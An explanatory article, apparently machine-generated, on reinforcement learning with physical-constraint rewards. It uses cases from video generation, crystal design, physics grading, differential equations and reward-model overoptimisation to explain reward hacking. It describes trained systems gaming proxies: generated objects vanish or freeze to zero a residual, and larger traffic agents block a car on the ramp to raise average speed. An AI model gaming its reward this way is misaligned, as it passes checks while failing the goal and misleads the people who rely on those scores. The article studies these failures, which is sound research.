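# Reinforcement learning with several physical-constraint rewards: how agents satisfy the checks and miss the rule

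## What does it mean to reward an agent for obeying physical rules?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does, so nobody has to show it a correct answer. The system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers have long used this method to teach robots to walk, and they now also use it to improve language models, video generators and programs that propose new materials.

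Physics is an appealing source of rewards because many physical rules can be checked automatically. For example, a dropped ball accelerates at a constant rate, and a foot that bears weight should not slide. A designer can write a small test for each rule, add up the scores and train an agent on the total. The designer hopes that an agent that passes all the tests will have learned the physics behind them, but sometimes it has learned only how to pass the tests.

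### Policy, output, reward, update

A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing what to do. A walking robot's policy takes in joint angles, the body's speed and the speed the user asked for, and gives a probability to each possible movement. A generative model also counts as a policy. It takes a text prompt or random noise and produces a video, a crystal structure or a worked solution, with some outputs more likely than others.

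The reward is the number that an output earns. A robot acts many times a second, so its rewards arrive in a stream, and Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, a study of a four-legged robot, train on the usual total, the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less. A video generator instead produces one finished clip and gets one score. In both cases, J(π) is the reward a policy π earns on average, and each update changes the policy's internal parameters in a direction that should raise J. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz ran 5,000 rounds of this training in about three hours.

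J measures only what the designers could put into the reward. They can seldom compute the true objective, the outcome they want, during training. For example, a materials designer wants a new compound that a laboratory can make, but no laboratory can try to make a million candidates. So training increases a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several proxies that a machine can compute without a human grader, including test pass rates, proof validity, simulator scores and constraint satisfaction.

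A constraint reward is a proxy reward for satisfying one known regularity of the domain. The checker is whatever computes this reward from an output. Checkers differ a good deal in what they can get wrong.

### Four rules and their checkers

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained a video generator on clips of falling, thrown and sliding objects. Under constant forces, an object's velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next, so any three successive velocities satisfy v₃ − 2v₂ + v₁ = 0. Velocities of 2, 4 and 6 pixels per frame give 6 − 8 + 2 = 0, while velocities of 2, 4 and 9 give 9 − 8 + 2 = 3. The 3 is the residual, the amount by which an output fails to satisfy an equation. Training pushes the square of the residual towards zero.

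Generated pixels carry no record of velocity, though, so the team gets velocities from an optical-flow model, a neural network that estimates how far each part of the picture moved between two frames. This is a surrogate model, meaning a learned model that estimates a quantity that is impractical or impossible to measure directly. The team is therefore applying an exact equation to estimated velocities.

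Crystal design also relies on surrogates. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, score a crystal by its energy above the hull. The hull is the lowest energy that a mixture of known materials with the same overall proportions of elements can reach. A crystal far above the hull could release energy by breaking up into that mixture, so a stable crystal has an energy above the hull of zero or close to zero. Calculating energies from quantum mechanics is slow, so the team uses a learned potential called UMA instead. The stability reward is minus the energy above the hull, in electronvolts per atom, limited to the range from −1 to 0. A crystal on or below the hull scores 0.

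Two similar rewards, based on different learned potentials, differ in how they treat crystals that appear to lie well below the hull. In *CrystalReasoner* (2026), the score keeps rising for these crystals because they are what the search is meant to find. Prakash and colleagues treat anything more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom below the hull as a failure of the potential and penalise it. Their choice looks safer, because a real discovery and an error in the potential produce the same predicted energy, and rewarding that energy would train the agent to seek both.

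A simulator computes the robot's score. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained in Nvidia's Isaac Sim, with 4,096 simulated environments running at once and a reward of 19 terms. One term penalises slipping by multiplying each foot's contact with the ground by the foot's velocity. The simulator generates both quantities, so neither has to be estimated, but they describe contact with a simulated floor. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022), an earlier study of robots on stairs and rough ground, mentions the risk that a policy will collect reward by exploiting inaccuracies in simulated contacts.

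Physics problems allow the simplest checker, an ordinary program. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, tested a reward for olympiad-style questions with these parts:

- 1 point for the right final answer
- 0.1 for putting an answer in the required box
- 0.15 for units
- 0.20 for a fraction in the working that algebra software can parse
- a deduction of 0.25 if an energy or momentum balance is off by more than 5%

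The program applies these tests consistently, which makes them easy to overrate. The unit test checks that each unit symbol after a number appears in a list of 32. It does not check that the unit fits the quantity, so a force given in seconds would pass.

*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) uses a more ambitious checker. Its pipeline translates a model's written reasoning into code, and unit tests compare the code with a library of 147 templates of physical laws. Reasoning that passes the tests earns the reward even when the final answer is wrong.

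When no formula can score an output, a designer can ask another language model to judge it. Yang does this to evaluate open-ended answers, but not in training. Changing the judge moved scores by up to 37 percentage points and could reverse the ranking of two models. Le and colleagues reject judges for their purpose because they think people and vision-language models can spot gross violations of a physical law but can't tell precisely how well a video follows it. That is a good reason to prefer an equation, even though an equation doesn't completely describe a good video.

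### From several scores to one update

Training needs a single number, so designers with several rewards need a rule of aggregation, a way to combine them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the common practice, a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Each r is one reward and each w is its weight. The weights determine how much of one reward it takes to offset another. In the robot's reward, perfect tracking of the commanded forward and sideways speed adds 5 per time step, while one joint at its position limit subtracts 100. A single violation cancels 20 steps of perfect tracking, or 0.4 seconds of walking. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set the penalty that high because earlier versions of the policy had hit the limits for a single step at a time.

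A combined reward can also be a product instead of a sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026), where language models write programs that solve equations, multiplies an accuracy score by a factor based on the equation's residual, so a small residual cannot make up for an accuracy of zero. The choice of how to combine rewards rarely has much theory behind it. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, call it an engineering choice that teams tune for each project. They also distinguish the main reward, which scores the task itself, from auxiliary rewards for other properties such as brevity.

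Once every output has its R, the update has to decide which outputs to encourage. Many of the systems in this field use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The procedure samples a group of outputs from the same prompt, scores them all and gives each one an advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends only on how an output compares with others in its group. Prakash and colleagues apply this comparison to crystals, starting every member of a group from the same noise. Le and colleagues need no groups because their penalty is differentiable, which lets them calculate from its gradient how to change the generator.

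Suppose a model answers a physics question four times, and the four answers form one group. The main reward r₁ is 1 for a correct answer, and the constraint reward r₂ is 1 if the program recognises the units. The weight is 1 for r₁ and 0.5 for r₂.

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | R | Advantage | Advantage from r₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, no units | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| B: wrong, with units | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.58 |
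| C: wrong, with units | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: wrong, no units | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

The mean of R is 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25. Their average is 0.125, and its square root is about 0.354. Dividing 0.5 by 0.354 gives 1.41.

With correctness alone, training discourages all three wrong answers equally. Adding the unit reward puts B and C exactly at the group average, so training no longer discourages them, although both are wrong. With Yang's smaller weight of 0.15, their advantages would still be −0.44, against −0.82 for D. If all four answers had included units, the unit reward would have raised every R by the same amount and had no effect on the advantages.

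(The arithmetic above divides the squared deviations by the number of outputs, as *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules, does. Liu and colleagues' figures imply division by one fewer, which would turn 1.41 into 1.22. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

### Passing the test and being good

Most physical laws are necessary conditions for a good output. Every realistic clip of a falling ball shows constant acceleration, so a clip without it is wrong. But constant acceleration is not sufficient for a good clip. If the ball hangs in the air, all three velocities are zero and the residual is 0 − 0 + 0 = 0, which is a perfect score. A clip with no ball in it also gets a perfect score, and Le and colleagues saw objects vanish when they trained on this residual alone.

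In the other domains, too, a result can pass a check without meeting the goal behind it. A pure metal in an unfamiliar packing can lie close to the hull without being a new compound. In one of Yang's examples, the correct answer is 19.6 newtons, but an answer of 42.0 with well-formed units and fractions still scores 0.45 out of 1. A robot that stands still does not slip and uses very little energy. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), a robot with an energy-based reward first learned to stand still and only later began to walk. Saving energy alone could not have made it walk, so something else in the reward had to outweigh the energy penalty.

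Adding more laws helps because each one excludes some useless outputs. But the outputs that satisfy every law still include all the good ones and any useless ones that the laws don't forbid.

This matters less when the test only filters clips. If a generator has never trained on the test, most of the clips that pass may well be good, because the generator rarely produces frozen or empty ones. Training on the test shifts the generator's output towards whatever passes most easily.

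Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the problem exact. A proxy and a true objective form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Reward hacking occurs when training moves from policy π to policy π′ and the score goes up but the result gets worse. Prakash and colleagues use the term slightly more broadly, for any policy that scores well on a proxy without achieving the goal, and this use is common.

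Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and 2. The proxy therefore ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order. If it counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out as long as they matter less combined than any single thing it includes. Physical-constraint rewards tend to fail this condition badly. For example, they check for constant acceleration but not for whether there is a ball in the video.

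A measure that people optimise tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. This general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 observation by the economist Charles Goodhart. Skalse and colleagues cite the example of universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look selective.

A hackable pair makes hacking possible, and a theorem in the same paper shows that this possibility is hard to rule out. Deciding whether hacking has occurred requires a point of comparison. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes the base policy, a reference behaviour such as ordinary human driving. A policy trained on the proxy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. For a video generator, the natural base policy is the model before training on the physics rewards, and the comparison requires a measure of quality other than the residual that this training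 reduced.

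## How can a correct physical law make a bad reward?

Le and colleagues trained several versions of one video generator on different combinations of rewards and compared each with the generator they had started from. Their main reward is based on a correct physical law, but training on that reward alone made objects vanish from the videos.

### What the residual leaves out

The team fine-tuned Open-Sora, a publicly available video generator, on 50,000 simulated clips of five motions: free fall, a horizontal throw, a throw at an upward angle, and sliding down or up a ramp. Given a text description and the first four frames of a two-second, 32-frame clip, the generator must produce the rest. This fine-tuned generator is the baseline. The reward training, which the team calls NewtonRewards, then reduces the square of the residual, v(t+1) − 2v(t) + v(t−1). A program computes this residual from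 the horizontal and vertical optical-flow velocities.

This expression is the latest change in velocity minus the previous one. Under any constant acceleration a, it equals a − a = 0. The residual therefore detects changes in acceleration but contains no information about the acceleration itself.

| Three downward velocities | Residual | What the clip shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 | a ball falling normally |
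| 1, 1.5, 2 | 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 | the same ball under half the gravity |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 | a falling ball that slows down, as if gravity pulled upwards |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | a ball hanging in the air, or no ball |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 | a ball whose acceleration doubles |

Gravity has no fixed value in pixels, so a reward about falling may leave out its strength. A ball twice as far from the camera covers half as many pixels in the same fall, and a generated clip doesn't record the distance. Leaving out gravity's strength makes the reward usable on any clip, but then every value of gravity passes.

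The squared residual also shrinks when everything slows down. If the velocities 1, 2 and 4 drop to a third of their size, the residual drops from 1 to 1/3 and its square to 1/9, even though the motion breaks the law as badly as before. So a generator can reduce its penalty gradually by showing less and less motion, and doesn't have to find the empty clip by chance.

### A "mass" reward that compares appearances

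To stop objects from vanishing, Le and colleagues added a second reward, which they call mass conservation. It uses V-JEPA 2, a pretrained model that turns video frames into lists of numbers describing their content. The penalty is the average squared distance between the numbers for the generated clip and those for a simulated reference clip. If the ball vanishes, the generated clip no longer resembles the reference and the penalty rises.

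The team reasons that mass is invisible but that an object's appearance gives some information about its material, and so about its mass. This reasoning is weak, because a hollow steel ball and a solid one can look identical. Mass also has no effect on the acceleration in any of the five motions. A falling object accelerates at g, and an object sliding down a ramp of angle θ with friction coefficient μ accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ).

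The second reward adds a reference clip with an object in it. This is a sensible repair, but it gives up part of the method's appeal. The residual can be computed from only a generated clip and a law, whereas the appearance reward requires a correct clip for comparison.

The team then ran an ablation, removing each reward in turn. Lower is better in every column except overlap, which measures how closely the area covered by the generated object matches the area covered by the real one.

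| Training | Position error | Overlap | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Appearance reward only | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.279 | 3.33 |
| Residual only | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Both rewards | 0.096 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 3.04 |

The appearance reward does almost nothing by itself. Combining it with the residual reward gives the best results on position, overlap and velocity. But the version trained on the residual alone, whose objects vanish, does best on acceleration, the quantity the law is about. Its acceleration error is 24% below the baseline's, compared with 8% for the two combined.

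The paper's supplement helps explain this. The average size of the motion in the clips is 0.102 for the baseline, 0.071 for the full method and 0.034 for the residual-only version. So the residual-only version, which has the best acceleration score, shows a third as much motion as the baseline.

The team's calculation of acceleration error can favour clips in which the object stays still. The program finds the object's centre in three successive frames, takes the second difference of the positions and divides it by the square of the time between frames. At 16 frames per second, this is the same as multiplying by 256. If the centre is one pixel off in the middle frame, the second difference is off by 2 pixels and the acceleration by 512 pixels per second squared, in a clip only 512 pixels wide. A slight wobble can therefore give a moving object a huge acceleration error, while a motionless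 object's error is just the acceleration it should have had.

Freezing may not account for the whole 24%. Constant acceleration also means less wobble, which is a real improvement. The residual-only version also slightly beats the baseline on position and overlap, which would be hard to explain if objects had vanished from most of its clips. But the acceleration error can't be the main evidence that a generator has learned to obey the law.

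The residuals in the supplement are stranger, because the version trained only to reduce the residual ends up with almost twice the full method's residual when the two directions are added. Its vertical residual does fall, from the baseline's 0.00114 to 0.00033. If these figures are averages of the residual itself and not of its square, shrinking all the baseline's motion to a third would already lower it to 0.00038, so the slowdown would explain most of the gain. The horizontal residual, however, nearly doubles, from 0.00051 to 0.00099.

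So the disappearing object was not the best way to satisfy the law. Training got stuck in a poor solution that was easy to reach, and the reference clip helped it towards one that also had a lower residual. An object that vanishes abruptly would produce a jump in velocity, which may explain some of the remaining residual.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the measure of quality. The residual-only version beats the baseline on all five metrics used by Le and colleagues, by an average of 8.1% (the full method's average gain is 9.75%). The metrics don't show the failure. The team noticed it by watching the videos and confirmed it by measuring how much the objects moved.

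### Faster throws and real falling objects

The team also tested the full method on conditions outside the training range, such as higher starting points, steeper ramps and different friction. There, the baseline's acceleration error rises from 3.32 to 6.15. With both rewards the error is 5.16, which is 16% lower than the baseline's. Position, velocity and overlap also improve, by between 3% and 10%.

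This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on the exact speeds and heights in the training clips. It is weaker evidence about the law, because the residual-only version is missing from the comparison and the acceleration error still favours objects that move too little. The full method's own error also grows by 69% when conditions change, against 85% for the baseline. (What success outside the training range can prove about learning a rule is a larger question.)

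The results are less impressive on 361 videos of real objects falling, where the acceleration error drops from 18.42 to 18.17, an improvement of 1.4%. Position and velocity improve by 1.1% and 2.4%. Overlap rises by 19%, but only from 0.020 to 0.024, so the generated object still almost never covers the real one. Le and colleagues describe this as strong transfer from simulation. Their method improves all four measures and beats the three alternatives they tried, but a generator with errors this large has not learned how real objects fall.

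### Rewarding the right path

A reward that compares a ball's whole path with a recording would catch both a frozen ball and one that falls under half the normal gravity, because both end up in the wrong place. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built such a reward in *PhysRVG* for collisions, pendulums, free fall and rolling. They used about 700 videos and kept around 50 of them for testing.

The generator sees the first five frames of a real video and continues it. A person marks the centre of each relevant object in the first frame, and the segmentation model SAM 2 tracks the object through both the real and generated videos. The reward is minus the average distance between the object's centres in the two videos. The designers don't have to write down any physical laws, because the real object's motion already follows them.

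With this distance as the only reward, the generator came to favour simple straight motion and to avoid collisions, probably because a badly generated collision can earn less than no collision at all. Suppose a real ball leaves a glancing collision at 30 degrees to its original course, moving at 10 pixels per frame. A generated ball that rolls straight on at that speed drifts away from the real one by about 5 pixels per frame. One that bounces off at 90 degrees drifts away by 10, so it earns less even though it correctly changes course after the collision.

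Zhang and colleagues responded by giving errors near a collision more weight. A program computes velocities from the object's positions, then accelerations from the velocities, and marks a collision wherever the acceleration spikes. Errors count triple in the collision frame, double in the frames next to it and once everywhere else, so a 4-pixel error counts as 12, 8 or 4 pixels. The generator produces 44 of the 49 frames in each training clip. If the error is the same in every frame, the three frames around one collision make up 7% of the total without the weights and 15% with them.

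The constant-acceleration residual in NewtonRewards penalises sudden changes in acceleration, but here the same changes mark the frames that matter most.

The measured benefit of the weights is small. The average distance in the test is 15.41 pixels with equal weights and 15.03 with weights of 1, 2 and 3. Raising the collision weight to 5 worsens it to 16.17. Adding reinforcement learning made a much larger difference, cutting the distance from 46.27 pixels with ordinary fine-tuning alone to 17.25.

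However, average distance is also the score that led the generator to avoid collisions, so it is a poor test of whether the problem is gone. The paper includes example clips in which the collision reward fixes the motion, but a count of how often objects rebound in the test clips would be more convincing.

The weights may also have a loophole. They work as intended if the program detects collisions in the real video, but the paper's pseudocode, read literally, detects them in each generated clip. A clip that skipped the collision would then have no spike and would not get the extra weight.

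An object can follow a perfect path while other things in the clip are wrong. Zhang and colleagues show balls that change colour after a collision, and one clip in which a second ball appears from nowhere. Their reward depends only on where the marked objects go, so neither mistake lowers it.

*PhysMaster* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the system to prefer the better of two clips, instead of using a formula for good motion. The clips are generated from the same first image with different random seeds. For falling objects, the better clip is the one closer to a simulation, and people choose the better clip for scenes where no simulation exists.

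A human judge can object to an extra ball even if nobody has listed extra balls as a fault. But this approach needs a correct answer or a person's judgement for its training scenes, and a physical law was attractive because it needed neither. In the falling-object test, ordinary fine-tuning halved the generator's average position error from 0.107 to 0.053, and preference training then reduced it to 0.049.

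### Equations with useless solutions

The same difficulty appears when the law is a differential equation. *PIRF* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains generators to produce physical fields, such as the pressure in porous rock or the swirl of a fluid, as values at every point of a grid. The reward is minus the squared residual of the governing equation, so its maximum is zero.

One of their test cases is Poisson's equation. In one dimension it is simply

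u″ = a

The equation u″ = a can describe a stretched string, where u is the string's displacement at each point x between 0 and 1, u″ is its curvature and a describes the load on it. If a is 2 everywhere, then u = x², u = x² − x and u = x² + 5x + 100 all satisfy the equation, because adding a straight line doesn't change the curvature. The equation alone doesn't determine the string's height or tilt.

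Boundary conditions remove this freedom. If the string has a displacement of zero at both ends, only u = x² − x remains.

But Yuan and colleagues have the generator produce both u and a, so it produces the problem as well as the solution. It could output u = 0 and a = 0, a flat string with no load. This satisfies the equation and the boundary conditions exactly, so it earns the top reward. The physics is correct, but the output is useless to anyone who wants a realistic variety of loads and responses. Only examples of such loads can supply that requirement.

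Their code for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion, has the same property. The residual is

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − 0.01 ∂²u/∂x²

and every term contains a derivative, so any constant field scores a perfect zero. The boundary condition here says that the two ends of the line must match, which a constant field also satisfies. Prescribing a varying starting state would rule it out.

In the experiments, reward training started from generators already trained on simulated data (50,000 examples for most of the equations), and their hacks were subtler than collapsing to constant fields. In the rock example, the simulated permeability, a measure of how easily fluid passes through, takes only the values 3 and 12. After long training on the reward, the generator produced voids in regions that should have been intact. In a turbulent fluid, the version with the lowest residual had visibly distorted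 swirls.

Yuan and colleagues reduce these problems with regularisation, which means discouraging training from moving the generator too far from its starting point. In its basic form, the objective becomes

reward − λ‖θ − θ_base‖²

where θ stands for the generator's parameters, θ_base for their values before the reward training and λ for the strength of the penalty. In practice the team uses a cheaper version, stopping early and averaging the new parameters with the old ones. They also update only the layers that produce fine detail. The residual at a point depends only on neighbouring points, so fine detail is enough to reduce it, and the frozen layers preserve the overall structure.

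The resulting residuals are very low, in most cases lower than those of the simulated data itself:

| Equation | Simulated data | Generator before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0106 | 0.201 | 0.0017 |
| Darcy (porous rock) | 16.4 | 18.3 | 1.3 |
| Helmholtz | 1.10 | 2.88 | 0.17 |
| Poisson | 1.20 | 4.84 | 0.19 |
| Kolmogorov (turbulent fluid) | 14.0 | 206 | 19.3 |

The paper treats the simulated data as a gold standard and is too generous in describing this result as matching or exceeding its physical precision. The simulated fields come from established solvers, and their residuals are above zero at least partly because the checker estimates derivatives from differences between neighbouring grid points. These estimates are rough where the permeability jumps from 3 to 12.

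A generated field with a residual twelve times lower than that of the simulator's solution may be closer to the true physics, or it may fit the checker's approximations better, for example by softening those jumps. The residual can't distinguish between these possibilities. The team relied on looking at samples to judge realism and variety.

Boundary conditions are less reliable in practice than in the string example. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, studied a point that wanders randomly along a line while a controller pushes it left or right. A neural network has to learn the probability that the point reaches a target within a time limit. This probability satisfies a differential equation with a known exact solution. Its value is 1 at the target and, once time has run out, 0 everywhere else. The residual here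 is an error to minimise rather than a reward, but the incentive is the same.

The researchers trained the network ten times on the equation and boundary errors. Four runs succeeded, but the other six settled on nearly trivial solutions with much worse control, even though their equation and boundary errors were no larger than those of the successful runs. When the researchers simulated the point's movements and compared them with the predictions, the failed networks did have far larger errors. Training on simulated movements first and gradually introducing the equation worked in all ten runs.

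This is consistent with a theorem in the same paper, which guarantees an accurate solution when the equation and boundary errors are small. The theorem assumes that the function has limited steepness, and its guarantee weakens as the function gets steeper. Training checks the equation at only 1,000 interior points per update, so a function that is almost flat except for one very steep strip could pass at nearly all of them.

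### Three different faults

A single physical law can fail as a reward in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

**The law does not fully specify the desired output.** The vanished ball and the unloaded string are examples. In both cases the output obeys the law but is useless, even if the measurement is perfect, so a better optical-flow model would not help. The designer has to add what the law leaves out, through a reference clip, a boundary condition or data.

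**The instrument misreads the output.** The law applies to the motion of an object, but a program has only pixels to work with. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of the field, note that reliable supervision for motion is scarce and expensive, which pushes developers towards proxy metrics and learned evaluators that may be biased. (The learned models that estimate crystal energies have the same weakness.)

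NewtonRewards compares the flow at each point of the picture from one frame to the next and does not follow the object. Suppose a ball moves at a steady 6 pixels per frame and covers a certain point in only one frame. The velocities at that point are 0, 6 and 0, and the residual is 0 − 12 + 0 = −12. The reward therefore penalizes the ball even though it obeyed the law, while a motionless ball would avoid the penalty. This may partly explain why even the full method shows 30% less motion than the baseline.

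Tracking the object avoids this error but introduces others. Zhang and colleagues take the average position of an object's visible pixels as its centre, so a ball that rolls halfway behind another appears to shift sideways. They also found that SAM 2 was noticeably less accurate when it tracked both colliding objects at once, so they now run it separately for each.

**The law does not apply to the scene.** Acceleration is constant only when the forces are constant, and an impact adds a sudden large force. Suppose a ball falls with velocities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, hits the floor and rebounds with velocities of −2 and −1. The residuals around the bounce are −2 − 8 + 3 = −7 and −1 + 4 + 4 = 7. A ball that passes straight through the floor, with velocities of 3, 4, 5 and 6, has a residual of zero throughout. The impossible clip therefore earns a higher reward than the correct one, even with perfect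 measurements.

This probably matters in the team's own data. Le and colleagues drop objects from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. If these are heights above the floor, the fall takes 0.32 to 0.55 seconds, or five to nine frames of a 32-frame clip. The generator receives the first four frames, so only a few generated frames show free fall before the landing. Ji and colleagues, who built their falling-object clips with the same simulator, explicitly include the collision with the surface in the task.

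A milder version of the problem occurs when an object slides up a ramp. If the object stops and slides back, friction reverses direction. On a 30-degree ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.06, the acceleration drops from 5.4 to 4.4 metres per second squared at that moment.

Switching the residual off around impacts, an obvious fix, requires a program to decide what counts as an impact. If the program uses spikes in acceleration, as Zhang and colleagues do, a generator could escape the penalty by making an object jolt in mid-air.

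## Why does stronger optimisation widen the gap between score and goal?

Stronger optimisation can find rarer outputs, and a reward that works well on ordinary outputs may be very inaccurate on rare ones such as empty clips.

### Choosing the best of many

The simplest way to optimise is to generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Suppose each output has a true value V and the checker adds an independent error X, both drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score, V + X, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the top score among 1,000 outputs averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

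*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the share of such a score that is true value as the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances. Here that share is one half, so the winner's true value is about 2.3.

| Outputs to choose from | Top score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

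The gap between score and true value keeps growing, but the true value grows too, so this isn't reward hacking. A designer who expected 4.6 gets 2.3, which is still much better than the average output.

Selecting harder can make the result worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose every error is at least 1 and the chance of one larger than x is 1/x². The largest of 1,000 errors is then typically about 38, while V rarely exceeds 3, so the error almost always determines which output wins. The winner's true value averages only 0.08. With a million outputs, the top score rises to about 1,200, typically, but the winner's true value averages only 0.003.

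A hand-written physical check usually has a maximum score, because no residual can be better than zero. But its errors still depend on the output. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a motionless object with a residual of exactly zero, while measurement noise gives every moving object a small residual. Best-of-n then picks a motionless clip whenever the sample contains one. The chance of that is 1% for n = 10, 63% for n = 1,000 and over 99.99% for n = 10,000. Giving full marks to any residual within the measurement noise would help, because motionless clips would then only tie with good ones.

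### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes under optimisation, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true objective. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences and then optimised a language model against the proxies.

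They measured how far the optimised policy π had moved from the original policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π favours outputs that were rare under π₀. For best-of-n it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that the gain in true reward followed these curves:

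best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline less severe.

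Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, included the effect of data and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 40%. A hand-written law isn't learned from comparisons, so M doesn't apply, but K still does. If true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no reward can produce a gain above σ√(2K). When choosing the best of 1,000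 samples, the limit is 3.44σ, and a perfect checker would reach 3.24σ.

### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied hand-written rewards, which are closer to physical checks. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward.

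Five of the nine rewards led to a lower true reward, abruptly in four cases. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the car on the ramp never reached its destination. A designer who had seen only the smaller networks would have had no sign of this behaviour.

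Longer training, finer control and better observations also tended to lower true reward in the cases the team tested. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward stayed positively correlated even after the agent had learned to exploit the proxy, so a positive correlation is weak evidence of safety.

More capability isn't always harmful. In one version of Riverraid, the reward favoured surviving without shooting, and larger networks both flew better and scored more points. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. The comparison covers only two sizes, but it suggests that size matters mainly when it helps training reach a loophole.

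### How often are two rewards safe from each other?

For the cleaning robot described earlier, a reward that counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is safe only if the robot's choices are fixed rather than random. A robot that cleans just the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy wrongly ranks it below the first robot.

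Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that you can slightly change all the action probabilities of some policy in the set, in any combination, and the result will still be in the set. If two rewards never rank policies in such a set in opposite orders, they must rank all of them identically, unless one reward gives every policy the same value. The theorem still applies if you consider only high-scoring policies, because they also contain an open set.

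For a finite list of policies, however, any reward has some other useful reward that never reverses its ranking of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this result, requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. The same paper proves a similar impossibility for agents that use an imperfect model of the world, but finds no matching guarantee for finite lists in that setting.

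The impossibility theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A check on digital clips meets both conditions if the whole clip counts as one action. It is less certain that the theorem's open-set condition holds, because a neural network can't adjust the probability of every possible clip separately. Even if it doesn't hold, the check and the goal still rank a motionless clip and a good but slightly noisy one in opposite order. The theorem's practical weakness is that designers can't use it to predict whether training will ever move from the good policy to the bad one.

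### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

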